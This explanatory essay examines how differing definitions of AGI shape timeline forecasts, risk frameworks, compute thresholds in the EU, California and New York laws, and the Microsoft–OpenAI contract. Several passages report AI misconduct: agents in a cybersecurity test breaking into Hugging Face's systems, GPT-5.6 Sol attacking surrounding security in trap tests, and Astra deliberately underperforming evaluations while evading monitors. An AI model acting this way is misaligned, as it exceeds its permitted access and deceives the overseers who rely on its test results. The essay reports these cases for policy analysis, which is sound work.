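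Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind report ten abilities separately instead of giving a single verdict on whether a system is AGI. For a business choosing software or a researcher looking for weaknesses, ten figures are more useful than a yes or no. Separate figures also make it harder for a high score on one ability to hide a low score on another. But someone who has tied a payment or a legal duty to the arrival of AGI still has to turn the ten figures into one answer, and choosing how to do that means choosing a definition.

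## How definitions change forecasts

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend heavily on the definition used. In one survey, AI researchers answered two questions about when machines would be able to replace human workers. The questions sound almost the same, but the answers were 69 years apart.

### Two questions about the same machines

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. They reached about 18,500 people, offered each $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. The results appeared in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

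Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,714 people answered one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The researchers defined HLMI as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which 774 people answered, applied the same standard to whole occupations instead of single tasks. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any job, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

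Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average curve reached 50 percent.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 percent chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
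| 50 percent chance by, in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

In the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out during those months. In the six years before that, the HLMI date had moved by one year.

The format of the question also changed the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a fixed probability, and the other half gave its probability by a fixed year. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's 50 percent date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasts for RAND in 2026, estimated that such differences in phrasing shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years. So the survey's dates are uncertain by a decade or more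 even when the definition is fixed.

As a third approach, Grace and her co-authors asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then projected that rate forward. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL.

### Why the answers are so far apart

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, unless a job is more than its tasks. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the respondents forecast that FAOL would arrive decades later, as respondents had in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, gave a 50 percent chance of FAOL within 122 years.

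Careless answers explain little of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. In 2023, 196 people gave at least one impossible set of answers, in which the chance that something had already happened fell over time, and the researchers removed those answers. Random mistakes would make the dates noisier, but they wouldn't put FAOL later than HLMI in three surveys in a row.

Averaging explains some of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined the raw answers and found that opinion on FAOL was split. One large group gave it almost no chance of happening by 2080 or 2100, and another thought it almost certain. If four researchers in ten give something almost no chance, the other six must give it about 83 percent on average for the overall average to reach 50 percent. The year 2116 comes from this kind of averaging and reflects neither group's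 view. But the gap also appears without averaging. Among people who named a year for a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

Respondents may also have had different kinds of work in mind. In the 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest that "occupations" brings physical work to mind in a way that "tasks" does not. The people who answered about FAOL had also just forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases could have made them more cautious. The occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics, which now looks like a poor guess.

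The HLMI question also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. This difference would explain a 69-year gap only if respondents thought a very long disruption was likely.

Finally, some people may have answered about adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. They also compare FAOL with machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that is much less demanding than "every task better and more cheaply". If specialists in forecasting can misread the two questions, researchers who were paid $50 to complete the survey probably did too.

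The survey can't show how much each of these explanations contributes. A version that asked about all occupations without first naming four of them would at least measure the effect of question order.

Few readers learn that there were two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, while the other 13 gave neither. He therefore combined the answers to both questions, and got a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This stops people from choosing the date they like, but if respondents had different things in mind when they answered the two questions, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. He also recommended reporting a range of years instead of a single one, which avoids this problem.

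Forecasts also depend on whether a definition requires every task or nearly every task. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), people at three AI conferences in 2018 estimated when machines could do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. The median forecast gave an even chance of 90 percent of tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50, so going from 90 to 99 percent would take as long as reaching 90. A definition that requires only "most" work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, would be met long before one that requires every task.

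### How Metaculus makes the question checkable

Metaculus is a website that scores people's forecasts of events once the outcomes are known, so somebody must eventually be able to settle each question. One question is about the first "weakly general AI" and another is about the first "general AI".

For the weaker version, a single system must pass four tests, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes in plain language:

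- It must do well enough in a Turing test to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It must score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages.
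- It must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

To count as "general AI", a system must pass the model-car task, the two written tests already described, and a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, lists three ways to settle it: someone demonstrates a system that meets every condition, the developers state confidently and credibly that their system would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two experts he chooses votes that a system meets them.

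In the second half of 2026, Metaculus gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, and had not marked either question as resolved. Both dates are slightly later than in older copies of the questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of 11 December 2026, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had April 2030. The dates probably moved back because somebody has to run all four tests on one system and publish the result, not because AI became less capable. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer steps than most people need, but that doesn't count toward passing the tests unless someone also tests it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

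A system could also meet the conditions without persuading anyone that AGI had arrived. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would…*, describes a hypothetical developer who takes a language model such as GPT-5 and trains it further on SAT problems, Winograd questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would be a single system, as the question requires, and could explain its answers. But the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks, so the developer would have met the conditions with a less general model.

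The conditions for general AI are harder to meet in this way, but some forecasters distrust them too. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that the market's creator will judge that the system that settles the Metaculus question isn't general AI. Only a handful of people had traded, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

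Metaculus forecasters don't seem to equate AGI with full automation either. On a related question, 28 of them gave a median forecast that 39.7 percent of the American population would have jobs five years after AGI, down from just under 60 percent in 2025. That would be a drastic fall, but it would leave more than 100 million people in work, so the 2030 date is not a forecast of the end of human labour.

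### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people call the arrival of AGI. In the first, a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it widely in products and workplaces. In the third, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between countries. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

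The gap between these events can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. AI could spread faster, since software needs no rewiring and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A capable enough system might even help firms adopt it. But user counts are a poor measure of the third event, because a firm can buy a chatbot for every employee and go on working as before.

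The RAND review concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement over dates, but not all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data reach very different conclusions. The review traces the rest of the disagreement to three questions: whether scaling up current methods is enough, how quickly an economy absorbs a new ability, and how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research.

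Experts can disagree widely even about a well-defined event. In a 2025 survey, experts gave the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. A vague definition can't explain this gap, because the list of problems is fixed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came the year after the survey.

The researchers who answered the 2023 survey were further off. They gave an even chance of AI solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, by around 2050. The question required the system to solve it "without more input from humans", and OpenAI's staff had guided their agents, so a strict judge could still say the requirement was not met. But that condition can hardly account for an error of 24 years. Most respondents were presumably wrong about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which is a reason to treat their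 dates for HLMI and FAOL cautiously too.

Colleagues can disagree just as much. In an Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked there, compared dates for named milestones, and their timelines differed by a factor of two or three. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected economic growth in the United States to exceed 5 percent a year around 2055 to 2060, while Barnett expected this around 2035 to 2040. Both were dating the same milestone, so different definitions don't explain the gap. Erdil thought that common sense, routine physical work and the ability to pursue a goal over time were much harder for machines than mathematics or code.

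### Forecasters who name their targets

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose forecast had shortened largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, made two predictions. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, quotes him saying AI is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" from matching the best human AI researchers. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports his broader forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

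In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, Erdil also gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median of September 2027 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including the model car | Median of November 2030 |
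| Patel | As good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project is harder to place in this table. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. According to Sarma and colleagues, the group's later forecasting model uses a more exact target, AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks. This target is close to Patel's second one and leaves out physical work.

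The year in the title is a different kind of number from the dates in the table. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that they had tried to describe what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Two people who both held these beliefs could think they disagreed because one quoted the mode and the other the median.

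### Comparing two forecasts

A few steps are enough to tell a disagreement about words from one about the world.

1. Write out both targets. Do they require every task or most tasks? Do they include physical work, and do they compare the machine with typical workers or with the best?
2. Decide whether each forecaster means that the system exists, that people use it widely, or that it has changed the economy.
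3. Put both forecasts in the same form, preferably as the chance of reaching the target by a given year.
4. Ask each forecaster about the other's target. If the answers come together, the disagreement was about words.
5. If they stay apart, look for something the two expect to happen differently in the next year or two.

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu took under a minute to agree on what they were forecasting when they discussed an AI that could take over a remote worker's job. Besiroglu was more optimistic, but said it depended on whether the AI had to do most of what people can do remotely or "literally everything". Erdil said he meant everything. Besiroglu then said his own date for that would be about five years, or 20 percent, earlier, so only a small disagreement remained once they were using the same definition.

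Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are also forecasts of different things. Erdil's date is for full automation, which covers ordinary jobs as well as expert ones and may include physical work, so some of the ten-year gap comes from the targets. Erdil's other forecast is closer to Patel's, since both concern AI at the level of the best experts. But Erdil's 20 percent is for a slightly harder target with an earlier deadline, and it counts only AI that arrives through an intelligence explosion. All three differences lower the number. A proper comparison would require Erdil's probability for Patel's target by the end of 2030, by any route.

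If Erdil's answer were still well below half, he and Patel would disagree about whether AI that is excellent at AI research soon becomes excellent at everything else. Patel thinks it will, and evidence could come fairly soon. If AI systems did most of the research at the leading companies for a year or two and still couldn't edit Patel's videos, that would count against his view.

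## How definitions change risk assessments, contracts and laws

Forecasters can disagree for years about what AGI means without consequence, but a government that ties a legal duty to AGI, or a company that ties a payment to it, eventually has to decide whether a system qualifies. Most lawmakers and safety teams avoid the term. Microsoft and OpenAI made terms of their contract depend on AGI and later removed them. These choices depend partly on whether a machine has to understand anything before it can do serious harm.

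### Harm without understanding

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of the share market) worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators, the program's only rule was to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

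None of these programs understood what a company was. Neither did the Slammer worm of January 2003, a 376-byte program that copied itself from one computer to another. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within about ten minutes Slammer had reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, too fast for anyone to step in.

Harm comes from what a system does, and both of these systems did harm by following a few simple rules very quickly. On this view, a risk assessor should find out what a system can do, how fast it works and what it is connected to. Speed makes a system more dangerous, even if it may not produce understanding, because a mistake can be over before anyone notices it.

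The argument shows that a system can be dangerous without understanding anything, but understanding still affects how a system fails and whether anyone can see the failure coming. A programmer who read Slammer's 376 bytes could work out everything it would ever do. Nobody can read a large language model that way, so developers test it in a sample of situations and expect it to behave similarly in others. That expectation is reasonable only if whatever makes the model behave well in the tests also applies elsewhere. A model that has learned to avoid certain actions without understanding why they are forbidden could fail as abruptly as a chess program does when someone changes the rules.

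In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built traps modelled on the incident, which gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have understood that it should keep to its task, or it may have learned to avoid this kind of trap. Both would produce a score of zero, and only a situation that nobody had prepared it for would show which is true.

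Understanding can also make test results less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, which Slammer could not have done.

Meaning and experience matter much less to this kind of risk. A program can break into a hospital's computers even if Searle is right that its symbols mean nothing to it. California's legislators took a similar view in SB 53, their 2025 law on the most advanced AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Among other dangers, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This doesn't require proof that the model has a mind. But whether a killing is murder usually depends on the killer's intent, so a court might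 still have to decide what the hypothetical human intended.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

The main AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the precautions they will take when a model reaches one. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Its highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

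- It can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- It can invent and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given to one of its models before. It released Astra two days later, and its president did not welcome everyone to the AGI era until then.

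Because of the rating, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its work, including its reasoning, and required a check on whether it behaves as intended (an alignment evaluation) before staff could use it. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The claim about AGI did not affect these precautions, and people have just as much reason to want them whether they think Astra is a general intelligence or nowhere near one.

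Ability thresholds still require judgment. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. The threshold requires success against "many" systems, so OpenAI had to infer from these cases that Astra would succeed against others.

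OpenAI also made the decision itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that no government cleared the model. American agencies examined it before release under a voluntary arrangement that expressly rules out licensing. In August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate such models, but only once they are on the market.

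### How laws define generality

The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models without using the term AGI. According to the definition reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The regulator contrasts this with a model that only spots faulty parts on a production line. The definition doesn't mention human ability. Early language models could meet it, so the most demanding duties apply only to models with "systemic risk".

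The EU AI Act links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Recital 111 explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with one another, whereas most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. A model could therefore no longer meet it because its competitors improved, without becoming any safer.

Because abilities are hard to measure, the Act also sets a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The two leading American state laws set a higher threshold and add a test of the company's revenue.

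| Law | Models it covers | Numerical threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | More than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or a decision by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output" | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Frontier models, including some smaller ones copied from them | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in total computing costs, or $5 million spent on copying |
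| RAISE Act, as rewritten in 2026 | Same as California | Same as California |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's switch from computing costs to revenue. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, copies most of California's definitions almost word for word. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

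Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns. A company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue would still have to report incidents in California, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework.

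### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers use compute because developers can count it before they train a model, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The extract in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers have to plan a large training run and set aside the computing power in advance. They can therefore notify the authorities early, and the Act requires them to do so within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

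California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology what to consider when it reviews the definitions each year from 2027. Developers should ideally know before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. A count of training operations does fairly well on all three, while "artificial general intelligence" would fail them all. A compute threshold also applies regardless of what the model turns out to be good at, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international limit on training runs, adds that tests of ability can't cover every potential risk.

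The link between compute and ability comes from the scaling laws. The legal compute thresholds are low by 2026 standards. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second continuously, 100,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold in 28 hours and California's in less than 12 days. Real chips don't always run at full speed, though newer ones are faster than this.

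Compute is an imperfect substitute for ability because the amount needed to reach any given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, developers will be able to produce it with 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. At the fast rate, a threshold that officials review once a year could be 60 times too high by the next review. According to the paper, if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to produce a dangerous ability, governments could no longer control dangerous models by monitoring compute.

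Developers can also get more ability out of a model without much more training:

- **They can use more compute when the model runs.** Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that existing thresholds count only training. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem did a huge amount of calculation, but none of their running time would count as training compute.
- **They can adjust an existing model.** According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it in the first place. California and New York add the two amounts together.
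- **They can train a small model on a large one's answers.** This is called distillation, and it is the copying in the table. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how the original New York law covered it. The rewritten definitions leave it out. The EU at least counts the compute that goes into generating artificial training data.

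Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thinks fixed thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari is more moderate and thinks compute is a useful first screen but can't be the whole system. The EU's threshold fits that view, because the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent.

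How a compute threshold should be updated depends on its purpose. If a law targets the most advanced models, the number should rise as companies train with more compute, or the law will cover ordinary models too. If it targets a fixed danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, the number should fall as models need less compute to pose that danger. A single number therefore cannot serve both purposes for long. California's yearly review is meant to keep its definition limited to the most advanced models, but the same law says that less advanced models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that legislators may then need to act again.

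### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI had a commercial agreement whose terms depended on whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would have no rights to AGI itself. The only definition of AGI that OpenAI had published was in its charter: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

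At first, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that if the six directors decided a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences would not cover it. OpenAI's directors could therefore deny Microsoft rights to a new system by applying a definition that nobody knew how to test for.

In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was in addition to outperforming people at most valuable work.

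The profit test protected Microsoft, because OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029. It is also a poor measure of intelligence. A chatbot that made a $10 profit each year from each of a billion users would make $100 billion in ten years without outperforming anyone. The condition about work would presumably exclude that case, but it brings back the difficulty of judging what a system can do, which the profit test seemed to avoid. Even the profit test depended on how much systems were able to earn, so the two companies could have disagreed about a forecast.

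The agreement changed again in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. A good deal depended on the declaration:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
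- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's licence for OpenAI's models and products ran to 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before AGI had been declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which lawmakers had also used in place of a definition of AGI.

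OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so an independent panel was a sensible improvement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies hadn't published a definition, the panel's criteria or its members. Both chief executives had also spoken dismissively of AGI, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had called claiming an AGI milestone "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Even honest experts would have had to choose among definitions that would classify the same model differently, and their choice would have decided who got the money.

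On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, the contract no longer had an AGI trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence to 2032 but lost its exclusivity. An accountant can check the payment date, percentage and cap without deciding whether a system is AGI.

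If the 2025 terms had still applied in September, the AGI claims made at Astra's launch could have put billions of dollars in dispute. But the companies had already removed the clause, so OpenAI could talk about AGI without affecting its payments to Microsoft.

### When to act, and who decides

One view of this history is that a vague term damages risk assessment. A company can declare AGI too early because it benefits from the announcement. Governments that wait for AGI before taking precautions can act too late, because a model can be dangerous while most definitions of AGI leave unclear whether it qualifies, as happened with Astra. When payments or rules depend on whether a system counts as AGI, the people deciding often have an interest in the answer.

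The other view is that thresholds on abilities make a definition of AGI unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues recommend reviewing plans when, for example, AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. They would base workforce policy on observed job losses instead of a date for AGI. These are better triggers than AGI because people can observe them, but measuring how much AI research is automated still requires defining "automated".

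The second view is stronger for deciding when to act. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold led to precautions several weeks before anyone at the company claimed AGI, and it would have led to the same ones if nobody had. But with ability thresholds, a party with a stake in the result can still make the judgment. SB 53 leaves large developers to define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it requires them to publish their approach, follow it and avoid materially misleading statements about it, which gives outsiders something to hold them to.

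The more serious loss comes from testing only the abilities on a list, because someone has to think of a danger before listing it. General systems are useful because people can apply them to things their makers didn't foresee. According to the recital to the EU's Act, the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release. A model that is safe on each ability alone might also be dangerous when it uses several together, and ten abilities make 45 pairs and 968 larger combinations. For example, a patient attacker needs to write convincing emails as well as find flaws in software.

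Ability tests also don't show what a model will choose to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested on how well they could build exploits, and they caused harm by attacking something outside the test. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by a model as a route to harm separate from misuse by a person, with its own tests and monitoring. A threshold for hacking ability would have given some warning that such an attack was possible, but no indication of whether the agents would attempt it.

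Compute thresholds partly make up for this because they don't depend on predicting which abilities will matter. Incident reports also help because companies can report events that tests didn't cover. But legal definitions of harm are also lists. In California and New York, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, acted in one of the listed criminal ways, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

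A trading system that caused another crash like the one in 2010 while following its owner's instructions would probably fit none of those descriptions. If it were a narrow program, neither law would cover it. New York's law also states that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property.
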